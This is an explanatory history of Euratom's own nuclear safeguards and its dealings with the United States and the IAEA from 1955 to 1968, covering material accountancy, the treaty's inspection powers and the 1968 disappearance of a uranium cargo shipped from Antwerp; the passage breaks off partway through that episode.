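# Euratom's own nuclear inspections and the 1973 verification agreement with the IAEA

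## What nuclear safeguards are, and which two agencies applied them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that outside inspectors use to check that civil nuclear material stays in its declared or peaceful use. Two organisations do this work in Western Europe. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had the right to inspect its member states' civil plants since 1958. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which is a few months older, does the same worldwide. Euratom's members resisted a second set of inspectors for years, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forced the two organisations to reach an agreement. Euratom, seven of its member states and the IAEA signed it on 5 April 1973, and it still sets out how their inspectors share the work.

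### Why reactor fuel is a weapons problem

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element with different atomic weights. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and keeps a chain reaction going. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most commercial reactors use uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment plants produce it by spinning uranium gas through hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. An operator who keeps feeding the product back through the centrifuges can produce highly enriched uranium, which contains 20 per cent uranium-235 or more. Uranium at the top of that range is bomb material.

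Almost all plutonium is man-made. It forms when uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons, so uranium-fuelled power stations inevitably produce some. Glenn Seaborg's team at the University of California first made it towards the end of 1940, according to Janssens-Maenhout's *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (2009), and within five years American reactors had produced enough for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In spent fuel, the plutonium is mixed with intensely radioactive waste products. A reprocessing plant separates it chemically, and the owner can then blend it into new reactor fuel or turn it into metal for a weapon.

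The nuclear fuel cycle is the path uranium takes from mine to waste. Mines and mills produce a uranium powder called yellowcake. Conversion plants purify it and, if it will be enriched, turn it into uranium hexafluoride. After enrichment, fabrication plants make the uranium into fuel assemblies, which spend some years in a reactor and then go to a cooling pond. The spent fuel then goes to long-term storage or reprocessing.

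Inspectors use "diversion" to mean removing material from a plant without declaring it, or using a plant to make undeclared material. Diversion is hardest at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count the large fuel assemblies. It is easiest where the material is loose, as gas, liquid or powder, and needs little more work before it can be used in a weapon. The sensitive stages are therefore enrichment, reprocessing and making fuel from separated plutonium.

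The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, report that critics have long thought these figures too high. Two American analysts argued in 1995 that a technically advanced state could manage with 1 to 3 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has given 4 kg as a hypothetical figure. The IAEA also aims to detect a loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, a loss of spent fuel within three months, and a loss of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. These deadlines largely determine how often inspectors have to visit, and so how much of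 a burden inspections are to the plant.

### Keeping the books on nuclear material

The basic method is material accountancy, which Rosenthal and colleagues compare to keeping a bank account. The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas, such as a storage vault, a reactor core or a processing hall. Each area can serve as an "account" because staff can measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, establish what is inside.

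From then on the operator records every receipt and every shipment, and sends regular reports to the authorities, who check them against the plant's own records. Adding the receipts to the opening stock and subtracting the shipments gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At intervals the staff also take a physical inventory: they count, weigh and analyse what actually is there. The gap between the two figures is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

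MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. According to the books, the closing stock should be 510 kg, but the staff measure 508 kg. The 2 kg difference is the material unaccounted for.

A difference of 2 kg can arise without theft. Every weighing and chemical analysis carries some error, and the 2 kg is the result of adding and subtracting four imperfect figures. If the staff can measure the closing stock only to within 1 per cent, that figure alone is uncertain by about 5 kg. Material also clings to the insides of pipes, tanks and glove boxes in thin layers that add up across a plant (known as "hold-up"), and some leaves in waste at concentrations too low to measure well. A plant that handles loose material and reports a difference of exactly zero every year would deserve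 a closer look than one that reports 2 kg.

So inspectors compare the figure with its limit of error, the range within which 95 per cent of measurements should fall. They also consider the material, since 2 kg of plutonium is a quarter of a significant quantity, while 2 kg of low-enriched uranium matters little. Large plants are the most difficult to check. A 1 per cent measurement error on 1,000 kg of plutonium is 10 kg, which is more than the IAEA reckons is needed for a bomb, and careful bookkeeping cannot reveal a loss hidden within that error.

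A small figure does not prove that nothing was taken, either. Someone who controls the accounts can remove usable plutonium and overstate the plutonium in the waste by the same amount, and the accounts will still balance. The IAEA has to allow for this because it is checking on the state itself, so its inspectors take their own measurements.

Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of forty cans, each holding about 2 kg of plutonium. If a state empties four of them, removing 8 kg in all, and leaves the cans on the shelf, counting the cans does not reveal the loss. If the inspector picks eighteen at random, the chance of including at least one empty can is about 90 per cent, and tipping that can shows that it is empty. If the state fills the empty cans with something of the right weight, the inspector needs a portable neutron detector. If the state also takes 0.1 kg from each of the other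 cans, the detector still registers plutonium in them, and the inspector needs either a much more precise measurement or a sample for chemical analysis in a laboratory. Each successive method costs more and disturbs the plant more. Inspectors usually use the cheap methods on many items and the expensive ones on a few.

Measuring nuclear material is slow, so inspectors try to avoid doing it twice. Once they have verified a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they can generally accept the earlier result. They use cameras in a similar way to monitor cooling ponds and reactor halls. A seal is meant to leave evidence of entry, not to prevent it. Because a clever opponent might defeat a seal, inspectors sometimes remeasure material even when the seal is intact.

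Iran shows what happens when this chain breaks. The IAEA estimated that, before American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, the country held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that if inspectors returned, their first task would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether material was missing, as Kelly (2026) reported for Reuters in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. Iran had not disclosed how much of the uranium survived or where it was. For 2025 the IAEA could draw no conclusion about the material at several Iranian plants, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

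Rosenthal and colleagues find no detected or reported case of a meaningful diversion of declared material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards. States that wanted weapons generally built separate, secret sites. This is good evidence that safeguards make declared plants an unattractive source of bomb material, though weaker than it sounds, since an unnoticed diversion would leave the same record.

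### The two agencies

The IAEA's Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. The agency is an independent intergovernmental organisation with members across the world, set up to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure that the projects it is involved in do not serve military ends. Its inspectors may go only where a state or group of states has concluded an agreement with it. Non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily open some civil plants to inspection, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept checks only on listed items. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and had nearly 1,400 cameras in place, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on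 innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Euratom is a regional body with a mainly economic purpose. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed its treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. Energy was short, and the founders wanted a nuclear industry quickly. Euratom's membership has grown with the European Union's, but it remains a separate legal body. Its inspectors worked for a separate Euratom Commission until 1967 and have worked for the European Commission since then. They may inspect civil material in every member state, including France, which has nuclear weapons, and their legal powers exceed the IAEA's in several respects. They may not inspect outside the Community or follow material into military processing or storage.

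The two agencies also test for different things. Under Article 77(a) of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission must satisfy itself that nuclear material is not diverted from its "intended uses as declared by the users". The European Commission (2025) cited Article 77 as the basis of its work when it announced new record-keeping rules for operators in June 2025. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks whether peaceful material is diverted to nuclear explosives. Its inspectors need not prove a motive, because the agency's 1971 model agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". *Viewpoint*, a 2026 article by Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, defines safeguards as measures to verify that peaceful material does not end up in weapons, but that definition would be wrong for Euratom's job.

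If an operator declares a batch of enriched uranium for a power station but uses it in a research reactor, Euratom would object because the use is not the declared one. The IAEA would want the records corrected, but once its inspectors had found the uranium in the research reactor, they would not object to its use there. If a French operator declares a batch for the country's weapons programme, Euratom has no complaint, because the treaty forbids it to discriminate between uses and a military use can be declared like any other. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, concludes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the Euratom Treaty is not a classical non-proliferation instrument, though she thinks its safeguards have a non-proliferation effect. In a country with only civil plants, the two agencies' tests mostly give the same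 result. For example, 8 kg of plutonium missing from a store would fail both.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, and all other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards to verify this. The treaty also commits its parties to work towards disarmament and protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. It has 191 parties. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

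For the Euratom members without nuclear weapons, joining the NPT meant admitting IAEA inspectors to plants that already had inspectors. In her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Mildenstein argues that Euratom's inspectors are as independent as possible because the Community employs them directly and no member state can influence them. She writes as an official of the body that employs them, but her argument is convincing where a single government might want to cheat. It is less convincing where members might shield one another, since the Community consists of the states whose plants it inspects. The IAEA was to plan its work on the assumption that any state might divert material and falsify its records. The two agencies therefore had to settle whether a group of states could be trusted to inspect itself.

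## 1955–1958: Euratom gains the right to inspect its own members

The founders of Euratom provided for inspectors in their treaty largely so that the six members could watch one another, and West Germany in particular. The question of whether these inspectors could also replace outside ones arose in early 1958, within months of the treaty taking effect, when Euratom was negotiating for American reactors and enriched uranium. Euratom refused to let American or IAEA inspectors follow the fuel into its plants, and the US State Department accepted this. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, tried hard that spring to persuade the department to reverse its position, but failed.

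### Monnet's plan and what survived of it

In the spring of 1955, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg proposed that Western Europe develop nuclear power jointly. On 1 June they discussed the idea at Messina, in Sicily, with France, West Germany and Italy, their partners in the European Coal and Steel Community. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a thesis that draws on American and British archives, describes an ambitious plan under which all nuclear production would be peaceful and Euratom would own the material throughout the fuel cycle.

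Jean Monnet, the French planner who had been the first head of the Coal and Steel Community, took up the plan in January 1956. His Action Committee for the United States of Europe wanted Euratom to be the sole owner of all fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and to keep it in peaceful use under tight inspection. Ownership was the stronger control because it would let Euratom refuse to hand over plutonium, while inspection could only reveal how it had been used. Guy Mollet, the incoming French prime minister, likewise argued that "whoever owns the fuel ... will be in a position to make nuclear weapons."

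Monnet also demanded equal rights for all members. This meant that if France could build nuclear weapons, West Germany could claim the right to do the same, and few people in Paris wanted that eleven years after the war. The simplest solution was for every member to forgo them. On 31 January 1956 Mollet backed Monnet and renounced the French claim to a weapon.

The renunciation did not last, because too many people in French politics wanted to keep the option open. By that summer the government offered only a four-year moratorium on building a device and insisted that every member except West Germany be free to continue weapons research in the meantime. It assured the National Assembly that Euratom would never control more than a fifth of France's nuclear programme. According to Ozga, France favoured inspection in the other five countries on security grounds but did not think it should apply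 to France. The Dutch objected that a military programme outside Euratom would "break down the whole conception of control".

West Germany's government had different complaints. It did not want Euratom to own fissile material, and suggested that the Community might have "custody" of it instead. It also did not want Euratom to make firms share their patents or to be the only buyer of fissile material, but on 6 November 1956 it accepted a purchasing monopoly, with exceptions for severe shortages and for abuse of the monopoly.

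Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, chaired the committee that had to turn these proposals into a treaty. He had already rejected a rival scheme from the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation because it would do nothing to reconcile France and West Germany. Even so, his report of April 1956 dropped the renunciation of nuclear weapons and left power programmes in national hands, and the governments reduced the Euratom Commission's powers further before they signed. The Community kept formal ownership of fissile material and kept its inspectors, who would deal directly with plant operators rather than through national governments.

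This bargaining largely explains why inspections under Article 77 of the treaty check whether nuclear material is used as declared, not whether its use is peaceful. The members wanted common rules, but France wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A general ban on military use would have applied to France, and a ban on West Germany alone would have violated the equality that Monnet had asked for. Both countries could accept checks on declared use and the exemption for military processing. West Germany had separately undertaken in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons.

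The need for American fuel pushed the drafters towards stricter inspection. The Six hoped to buy light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium, and for practical purposes only the United States could sell it. Ozga finds that the drafters borrowed from American domestic law, American agreements with other buyers and the Baruch Plan, Washington's 1946 proposal for an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. They hoped that allowing inspection at any time and in any place would impress the Americans. The treaty therefore gave inspectors unusually strong rights to examine members' nuclear material, although it was lenient about what members could do with it.

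Britain took part in the early talks but left because its officials did not want to share defence-related patents or pool material that their weapons programme needed. Britain's civil and military programmes had grown together, so even this weakened form of control was unacceptable to it.

### The quarrel in Washington

In early 1958, Euratom and the United States drew up a joint programme that was large for its time. Eisenhower (1958), in *Message from the President to the Congress*, described about six power reactors of American design, with a total capacity of a million kilowatts, due to be running by 1963. The reactors would cost up to $350 million without their fuel. The United States would lend up to $135 million of this and sell the Community up to 30,000 kg of uranium-235, net of returns. Congress allowed the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme,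 to buy back up to 4,100 kg of the plutonium that the reactors produced, more than five hundred of the IAEA's significant quantities.

Normally, American inspectors would have kept track of such material. Under its agreements with individual countries, the United States had access to operating records and to all the places and data it needed to verify that the buyer was keeping to the agreement. Britain and Canada had easier terms, and Euratom's negotiators wanted similar ones. In 1956 Monnet had told an American diplomat that it was "intolerable" for Europe to be under control while the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union were not. European companies also worried that American inspectors would learn their commercial secrets.

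Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the concession worth making. In *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1958), he told Lewis Strauss of the AEC on 23 May that Euratom would break off the talks if Washington insisted on its own inspection rights. He wrote that the new Community needed equal status and could not accept outside inspectors until the major powers did. He considered IAEA inspection politically impossible because, as the Europeans pointed out, its teams would include people from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He also thought that trusting Euratom with inspections would encourage it to build a thorough system.

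The decision also served Dulles's larger aim of a wider political framework for Europe. One French government had fallen in April over North Africa, and its successor was in trouble over Algeria. Dulles took the turmoil as evidence that Europe needed such a framework, and Euratom was one of the few pieces of it that already existed. In *Euratom and the IAEA*, an archival study of the dispute, Krige (2015) regards the decision as a sign of how committed Dulles and Eisenhower were to supranational institutions, which have powers of their own over member states.

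The AEC was uneasy about accepting Euratom's inspectors in place of its own, because this would abandon the principle that someone other than the buyer checks American exports. American officials also expected Japan and others to ask for the same treatment. On 8 June the *New York Times* reported that the AEC had raised objections. Bernard Baruch, who had presented the 1946 plan, read the article and wrote to Eisenhower the next day, asking for reassurance that Euratom would not inspect itself. But AEC staff had helped to negotiate the compromise, and Ozga finds that they too expected Euratom to walk out rather than admit American or IAEA inspectors. Strauss signed on 12 June.

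Euratom probably could have walked out of the talks, though with some loss. Britain was offering reactors that burned natural uranium and so needed no American enrichment, and American manufacturers were anxious not to lose the European market. But Dulles was relying on what the Europeans told him in the negotiations, and they had good reason to sound unwilling to compromise. An offer of Euratom inspection for a fixed number of years, followed by IAEA inspection, would have been a better test of how firm they were.

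The State Department also believed that it was giving up very little. Its *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, from June 1960, described America's unilateral safeguards as having "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them properly. This view was convenient for the department that had made the concession, but a mid-1958 progress report by the AEC and the State Department gives it some support. Lay sent the report to the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence committee, with his *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. By then, AEC teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors abroad and had met no difficulties. Keeping track of the fuel for a million kilowatts of European power stations would have been a far bigger job.

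### What the agreement gave the Americans and the IAEA

The United States and Euratom first set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding, signed in Brussels on 29 May 1958 and in Washington on 12 June. In the memorandum, printed in the Department of State Bulletin as *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Joint Nuclear Power Program* (1958), Euratom guarantees that American material and equipment, and any nuclear material produced with them, will not be used for any military purpose. This went beyond the Euratom Treaty, because Euratom's inspectors had to check that American fuel was used peacefully as well as for its declared purpose.

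The full agreement followed on 8 November. An annex, reproduced in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation With Euratom* (1959), lists what Euratom had to do in return for the right to inspect alone. It had to examine and approve the design of plants, require operators to keep records, and hold in its own stores any fissile material not in use. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times" to places, data and people, and were to take independent measurements. The two parties recorded their understanding that this was compatible with the IAEA's Statute. On paper, Euratom would use much the same methods as the IAEA, and the disagreement was about who should apply them.

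The United States kept a right to check Euratom's inspection system. The agreement provides for "frequent consultations and exchanges of visits" so that each side can be sure the system works. The two sides also exchanged letters confirming that this wording allowed verification "by mutually approved scientific methods", which meant that Euratom had to agree to any method the Americans wanted to use. If the system proved unsatisfactory, the United States could end the whole programme. This sanction was clumsy because it would have cut off fuel for the power stations of close allies, which a suspicion or a minor lapse would hardly have justified.

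The promises about the IAEA were weaker still. Euratom declared itself "prepared to consult" the agency to make the two systems "reasonably compatible". Euratom and the United States would discuss from time to time whether the IAEA might help with anything. The agency also received the first option to buy any plutonium that the reactors produced beyond the Community's peaceful needs. Euratom told Washington that if the IAEA set up a safeguards system, the two of them would consult about letting it take over. Myron Kratzer, a former American safeguards negotiator, later wrote that the agreement had been changed to ease the conflict with the IAEA, and called the additions "hortatory language". The description is fair, because none of the additions obliged Euratom to admit IAEA inspectors.

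In practice the Americans got less than they had been promised. In its 1960 briefing the State Department had described the United States as having the right to verify the system and satisfy itself that it was working. Ozga reports that Euratom never opened the consultations about an IAEA takeover. It also steered American checks towards its own headquarters, where AEC officials could discuss safeguards techniques but could not read the records or inspection reports. When they asked to visit plants and compare the material on hand with Euratom's books, Euratom refused on grounds of sovereignty. By 1967 the AEC had concluded that it could not judge whether Euratom's safeguards were effective.

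### Cole's case against self-inspection

Cole, a New York Republican, had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy before he went to Vienna. He wrote to Strauss on 12 May 1958 and to Eisenhower three days later. The letter to Eisenhower appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Western European Integration and Security*, whose editors could not find the letter to Strauss, though Ozga and Krige both traced copies.

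His main complaint was that Washington was undermining an agency it had just helped to create. The IAEA was supposed to eventually control all fissile material in civil use, and the United States was now exempting six of the most advanced industrial countries. He also thought this set an impossible precedent, because other regions would want their own inspectorates if Western Europe could have one, and he predicted a demand for a "Latinatom". He objected to the favouritism as well, writing that the United States sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

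Robert McKinney, who had represented the United States at the IAEA, also thought that American support for Euratom weakened the agency. The AEC and the State Department themselves warned, in the progress report that Lay circulated, that the special arrangement might draw criticism from countries with stricter terms. Dulles had drafted his letter of 23 May before he saw Cole's, and after reading Cole's he told Strauss that it had not changed his views. But Cole's talks with American officials did produce the option on surplus plutonium and the promise to consult the IAEA.

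Cole was right about the scale of the loss. An AEC paper that Ozga quotes called Euratom the best opportunity to establish safeguards in "a major area of the world where nuclear development is likely". The paper was written to support Euratom, but it also shows why losing Europe would seriously harm the IAEA. Inspectors learn their job in working plants, and the Six were about to build some of the first large ones outside the existing nuclear powers.

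His argument was weaker on timing, because in the spring of 1958 the IAEA had no safeguards system to offer. The progress report called finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system "a formidable problem". The agency also had other troubles that Euratom had not caused. American law did not allow the AEC to sell it nuclear material more cheaply than to users at home, so the agency struggled to compete with Washington's own bilateral deals. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, John McCone, who succeeded Strauss, reported after meetings in Geneva that Soviet, Indian and Western atomic leaders were all worried about the agency's prospects. If Washington had refused Euratom in 1958, the result would probably have been American inspection or no deal at all. Cole needed a date by which the IAEA would take over, and the promise to consult did not contain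 one.

The warning about a Latinatom is harder to judge because it depends on why Euratom got its privilege. The State Department gave two reasons. First, Euratom was a multinational body with real powers over its members. Any other region could in principle build such a body and would then have a good claim to the same treatment, as Cole feared. Second, the Six were NATO allies and Washington wanted to encourage European unity. Latin America could not copy this second reason, but it amounted to the favouritism Cole complained of. The department could therefore limit the precedent only by admitting that it was discriminating. In 1958 Washington itself was worried about Japan, which did bargain for equal treatment in the 1970s.

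### Is a supranational inspectorate self-inspection?

The State Department replied to Cole that the phrase "self-inspection" was misleading. It argued that officials from six countries, working for a Commission that no single government controlled, would inspect French, German and Italian plants under a treaty that the European Court of Justice could enforce. In 1960 the department told its witnesses before Congress that a "multinational inspection system" was in operation.

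This answer, like Mildenstein's later argument for the inspectors' independence, is strong if only one government cheats. The members had built the system because they did not fully trust one another, and if West Germany had diverted plutonium, France and the Netherlands would have had as much reason as anyone to want it found. A multinational staff also makes a cover-up harder, because the cheating government would have to silence other countries' nationals. Euratom was arguably better placed to detect such cheating than the Americans, whose inspectors visited only occasionally and whose government was reluctant to embarrass an ally.

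The defence is weaker when one member can impose its wishes on the rest, and France had shown during the drafting that it could shape the control system to suit its weapons programme. In December 1956 American officials still assumed that the Community would have access to French weapons research and to any weapons that followed. The treaty's defence exemption ruled out most of that access, and the Americans could not check for themselves because Euratom kept them away from the records.

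The arrangement also offered nothing to outsiders. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb more than most countries did, but it couldn't see what Euratom's inspectors found and had little reason to trust assurances from an alliance directed against it. The Europeans had a similar objection to the IAEA. Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, told the Americans that IAEA inspection would bring into the heart of Europe neighbours whom neither side trusted. The difficulty was real, but he may have overstated it. The IAEA's Statute requires it to consult a state before designating inspectors to go there, so the Six could have objected to Soviet inspectors and accepted Swedish ones.

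According to the State Department, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy raised no question about the safeguards during its long consideration of the programme, which Eisenhower had asked it to treat as urgent. The programme soon lost its urgency because energy was no longer short. By June 1960 the first call for reactor projects had produced one firm proposal, for a plant in Italy. That month the United States signed an additional agreement to supply fuel for European reactors outside the joint programme, again relying on Euratom's inspectors to monitor the fuel.

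## 1958–1968: How Euratom's inspectors worked, and a lost uranium cargo

The inspectors Washington had agreed to rely on drew their powers from Chapter VII (Articles 77 to 85) of the Euratom Treaty. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) keeps the chapter almost unchanged from 1957, apart from the names of some institutions. These powers were stronger than the IAEA's in most respects. Even so, in November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa carrying about 200 tons of uranium oxide that never arrived.

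### What the inspectors could demand

Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared, and that holders respect the supply rules and any safeguards promise the Community has made to an outside country or organisation. Euratom's inspectors in the plants therefore had to enforce the 1958 promise to the United States that American fuel would stay in peaceful use.

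Inspectors start with a plant's design. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs an installation that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must declare its "basic technical characteristics" to the Commission. Inspectors need this declaration to check how the operator has divided the plant into material balance areas. Regulation 7, adopted in 1959, put the requirement into effect.

The Commission must also approve the chemical method used at reprocessing plants. The choice of method affects how well anyone can track the plutonium. The approval may go only as far as safeguards require, so the Commission cannot use it to favour one country's technology over another's. Mildenstein argues in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that, even with this limit, it amounts to a power of authorisation over operators, which the IAEA does not have.

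Article 79 requires operators to keep records that allow the Commission to account for ores, "source materials" (chiefly natural uranium) and "special fissile materials" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). Anyone who transports source or special fissile materials must keep records too. Regulation 8 set out the details. As Ozga describes the system, operators reported their stocks and every movement of material, and had to open their full operating records on demand. Reporting was monthly, started at the mine and included small quantities in peaceful use.

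The Commission used these returns to keep its own running account of who held what material, and where. It could then compare the sender's and receiver's reports of a shipment. If a Belgian factory reported sending 500 kg of uranium to a German one, the German return should have shown 500 kg arriving, and an official could spot a mismatch without visiting either site. A purely national inspectorate would have seen only one of the two returns.

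Operators sent the reports directly to the Commission. They had to notify their own governments of what they sent, but the governments had no chance to edit the figures on the way. This protection was weaker in France, where the main operator in the early years was a state body, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, because a government that controls the operator can falsify the records before they are sent.

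Under Article 81, the Commission consults a government before an inspector's first assignment in that country, and this covers all the inspector's later visits. After that, inspectors need only show their credentials to have access "at all times" to the places, data and people needed for safeguards. The government may send an escort, but the escort may not delay them. Mildenstein points out that the treaty does not mention advance notice, and concludes that inspectors can arrive unannounced.

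If someone refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. That is very fast for a court, but still enough time for someone to move a few kilograms of plutonium. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The inspectors have no force of their own, so the national authorities must enforce the order. This works reliably when a company is resisting, but poorly if the government itself is hiding something.

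The treaty treats governments and companies differently when inspectors find a breach. The Commission can give a government a deadline to put matters right, and must inform the Council of Ministers. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or any other member state can take it directly to the Court, without the preliminary exchange of arguments that Community law normally requires. For companies, Article 83 lists four penalties:

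- a warning
- the loss of benefits such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission imposed no formal sanctions until 1990. The record of sanctions alone doesn't show whether operators behaved well for three decades or officials preferred to settle problems quietly.

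The treaty also sets no minimum number of inspectors or visits, so its strong language on access is not evidence of how closely inspectors watched any particular plant. They had fewer large American reactors to visit than planners had expected in 1958, because the joint programme with the United States had started slowly.

### Who owned the material, and what France could take out

Article 86 makes the Community the owner of special fissile material. This was what remained of Monnet's plan. But Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use it, so the Community lacks most of the rights an owner normally has. Mildenstein therefore describes its ownership as nominal.

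Article 80 follows the same pattern. The Commission may order operators to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in stores it supervises. This is weaker than the control Monnet wanted, because the Commission must return the material "forthwith" when the operator asks for it. An operator who wanted to stockpile plutonium could therefore ask for it back.

The Community's ownership of special fissile materials strengthened the argument that safeguards were no longer a matter for national governments. In 1978 the Court of Justice reasoned that any loss or misuse of these materials was the Community's concern because they belonged to it. The Community did not own natural uranium, which is not special fissile material, so the 200 tons that disappeared in 1968 belonged to whoever had bought them.

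The largest gap in the system is in Article 84. Safeguards may not extend to material for defence needs while it is being "specially processed" for that purpose, or afterwards, once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption depends on what is happening to the material, not on which country or plant it is in. Plutonium in the spent fuel of a French civil reactor was therefore subject to Euratom's accounting until France began processing it for a weapon. Inspectors could check how much plutonium left the accounts, but they had no right to find out what happened to it next.

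In the first decade this clause mattered only to France, which tested its first nuclear device in 1960. None of the other five members was building a weapon. The exemption also seems to have covered more than its wording allowed. According to Ozga, the Commission was in theory entitled to the basic technical characteristics of every nuclear plant, civil or military, but did not get them in practice.

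The wording does not mention France, though, and any member could in principle have invoked it. The obstacle for West Germany was its 1954 undertaking not to make nuclear weapons, which Euratom's inspectors had no mandate to enforce. A clean Euratom report therefore could not have reassured Moscow, even if every figure in it was correct.

### How it compared with the IAEA

In its first annual report, in September 1958, Euratom's Commission suggested that its right of control might be "the first step towards world-wide control of atomic energy". By 1967 governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the officials who ran Euratom's system had to defend it against a worldwide one. In March of that year their department compared the two in *Study on the Comparison between IAEA and Euratom Safeguards* (1967). It concluded that Euratom's controls on its materials were tighter and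 more complex, but that the two agencies' methods were comparable and compatible. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds the French original with a short English summary.

The department stood to benefit from both parts of this conclusion. If Euratom's control was tighter, its members gained nothing from a second set of inspectors, and if the methods were compatible, the IAEA could accept Euratom's results without sending its own inspectors into the plants. But the rules themselves support most of the claim that Euratom's control was tighter.

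Euratom and the IAEA differed most clearly in legal force. Euratom's regulations bound every operator in the six countries and were not negotiable, whereas the IAEA had to negotiate its access with each government. If a state refused an inspection, the IAEA could report it to its own members and to the United Nations, withdraw its help and ask for its materials back, but unlike Euratom it had no court that could order access within three days.

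Euratom also covered more than the IAEA, accounting for civil nuclear material from the mine onwards in all six countries. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, for small reactors, and extended them to reprocessing plants only in 1966 and to fuel fabrication in 1968. Most of its agreements in those years applied to a particular reactor or supply of fuel, so a country could run one reactor under IAEA inspection and another without it. However, the IAEA checked for military use, which Euratom generally did not.

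The gap between Euratom's and the IAEA's rights of access was narrower than Euratom's admirers suggested. Ozga notes that the Euratom Treaty and the IAEA's Statute use the same language to give inspectors access to all places, data and persons. But the IAEA's inspectors had only as much of this access as each negotiated agreement kept, while Euratom's had the full right everywhere outside the defence exemption. Both agencies checked what operators had declared and did not routinely search for secret plants.

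To outsiders, at least, the IAEA's one clear advantage was its independence. Euratom's inspectors reported to the Commission, and Chapter VII does not require the Commission to tell anyone outside the Community what they find. The IAEA's inspectors report through the Director General to a Board of Governors that includes rival powers, so a group of allies would find it much harder to keep a bad result to themselves. Euratom had a bad result to report within two years of the comparative study.

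### The cargo that left Antwerp

On 29 March 1968 Asmara Chemie, a small West German chemical firm, signed a contract to buy 200 tons of uranium oxide, or yellowcake, from a Belgian company, Société Générale des Minerais. Time's *High Seas*, an investigation published in 1977, put the price at $3.7 million and found that Asmara had never bought uranium before. Yellowcake can't be used in a bomb without further processing, but Israel's reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, could turn some of it into plutonium.

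Under Euratom's rules, yellowcake was source material. The seller had to account for it and record its movement, and any company that meant to use it had to declare its plant. Moving it out of the Community required a special permit. This was a problem for the buyers, whose first contract named a processor in Casablanca, a firm that specialised in seaweed. Time reported that in August 1968 they amended the contract to name SAICA, a Milan paint company, which was to mix the uranium with another substance and return it to Asmara in the same drums.

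The change removed the obstacle, but the uranium still had no genuine user. The shipment from Antwerp to Genoa now counted as a delivery between two member states, even though the ship would spend two weeks in international waters. Euratom's supply officials in Brussels, rather than its safeguards inspectors, cleared the contract. They reportedly asked whether uranium could serve as a chemical catalyst, the use Asmara had given, and learned that it could. They do not seem to have asked whether Asmara could use 200 tons of it.

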